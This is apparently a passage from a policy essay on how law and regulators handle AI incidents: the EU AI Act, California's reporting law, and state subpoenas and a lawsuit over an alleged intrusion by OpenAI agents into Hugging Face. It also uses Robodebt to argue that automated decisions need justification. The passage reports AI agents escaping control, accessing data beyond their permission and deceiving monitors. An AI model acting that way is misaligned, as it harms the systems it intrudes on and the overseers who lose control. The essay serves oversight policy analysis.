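Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights, to national authorities. A provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers can send an incomplete report first, which helps when they need more time to interpret what happened.

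But the deadline runs from when a firm becomes aware of a problem, so a firm that fails to understand its own alerts has more time. Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk duties, so neither article is likely to have much effect before December 2027.

The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and request access to it through its API or source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers of the models with the greatest potential impact must also report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

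These powers could help after a failure such as a flaw in Model A. They fit the Hugging Face incident less well, because the Act excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already commercially available, but most of the activity came from the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, so it is unclear how far the Commission could have pursued the incident.

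Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that agents can make it unclear who is responsible for enforcing the Act, which splits enforcement between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office. They argue that such occasional oversight does not enable regulators to follow agents and intervene when necessary. Regulators would also need technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for.

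California has a more specific law, in force since January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which most other laws don't cover. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception that undermines a developer's monitoring counts only in limited circumstances. An intrusion that exposed another company's data could fall outside the definition.

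#### Powers used after Hugging Face

American states mostly relied on older, general powers. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to keep everything relating to the intrusion. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California served its own subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

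A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records, but the investigator has to know what to ask for. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says it received a small amount of public material and a few dozen redacted communications. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, adds that the company had made only 27 of the incidents public.

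If these claims are correct, outsiders knew of about a third of the cases the company had counted. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 cases are losses of control, not confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face attack.

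OpenAI rejects the state's account. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson says that the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

The remedies California seeks include court orders to change the company's conduct, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. That order would still come long after the tests in question.

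With compulsory reporting, investigators would rely less on guessing what to request. It would work only if the law defined incidents broadly enough to include near misses and someone outside the company could check for omissions. The Decoder reports that METR argues for independent investigations that also examine root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner, but neither would be fast enough for an authority that has to stop something the same day.

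### Decisions that someone can justify

So far, the difficulty has been getting a finding to someone with power before it is too late. A deeper objection is that governing also requires justifying the decision. When an authority freezes an account or shuts down a service, the person harmed is entitled to a reason and a chance to contest it. A monitor's risk score is not such a reason. On this view, governing requires a person who can explain why the decision was right, so an automated system that only detects and blocks cannot govern, however accurate it is.

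Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can happen when an authority ignores this. From 2016, a government system compared the income welfare recipients reported with their annual tax records, often dividing a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the second half. Averaging would assign him A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing, and the government could demand that he repay benefits he had been entitled to.

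The scheme had records on everyone involved, and it did well by the standard of premise 6, since the agency that ran it could act on the findings by collecting debts. But the averages did not establish what people had earned in a given fortnight, so an official required to justify one of these debts from the evidence would have struggled. Instead, recipients often had to prove the calculation wrong. In 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and in 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

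The objection is strong against penalties and other lasting burdens, but weaker against brief emergency measures, which officials can justify in advance. When an exchange pauses trading after a 10% move, nobody has to explain the cause. Rule-makers have already argued that a five-minute pause is worth the disruption, and traders know the rule. Similarly, Hugging Face did not need to know who was attacking before it cut off access to its own systems.

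Putting people in charge doesn't guarantee good decisions either. People let the test continue on 27 June. They may also rely on explanations they cannot fully check. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack with AI agents, and METR used them to read most of the transcripts. A responsible official would need to check at least some of the original events behind such a reconstruction, or their justification would only repeat what another system had produced.

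A sensible compromise is to require better reasons for measures that burden the shop more. The payment service could automatically hold a suspicious payment for an hour. To freeze a shop's account for a day, an employee might have to record a reason and notify the shop. A fine would require evidence that the shop could examine and challenge. Each step gives investigators more time, and the hold and the freeze expire unless somebody can justify continuing them.

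Someone must also have the authority to end a pause. OpenAI's decision to resume its tests on 7 July mattered as much as its earlier decision not to stop them. The company now plans to specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. *The Two Boundaries* does not analyse these questions. McCann accepts that accountability, legitimacy and the right to contest decisions are essential, and that a technical gate provides none of them.

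Across the ecosystem, it is often unclear who could make such a decision. If the twenty shops' agents drift to the same high price, each shop can say that its own agent followed ordinary instructions. A payment service could slow purchases from all twenty, but it has no mandate to decide what a fair price is. A competition authority could investigate, but in most countries it could not order all twenty agents to pause based on the pattern alone. Someone would first have to give an authority that power and decide what it must show before using it.
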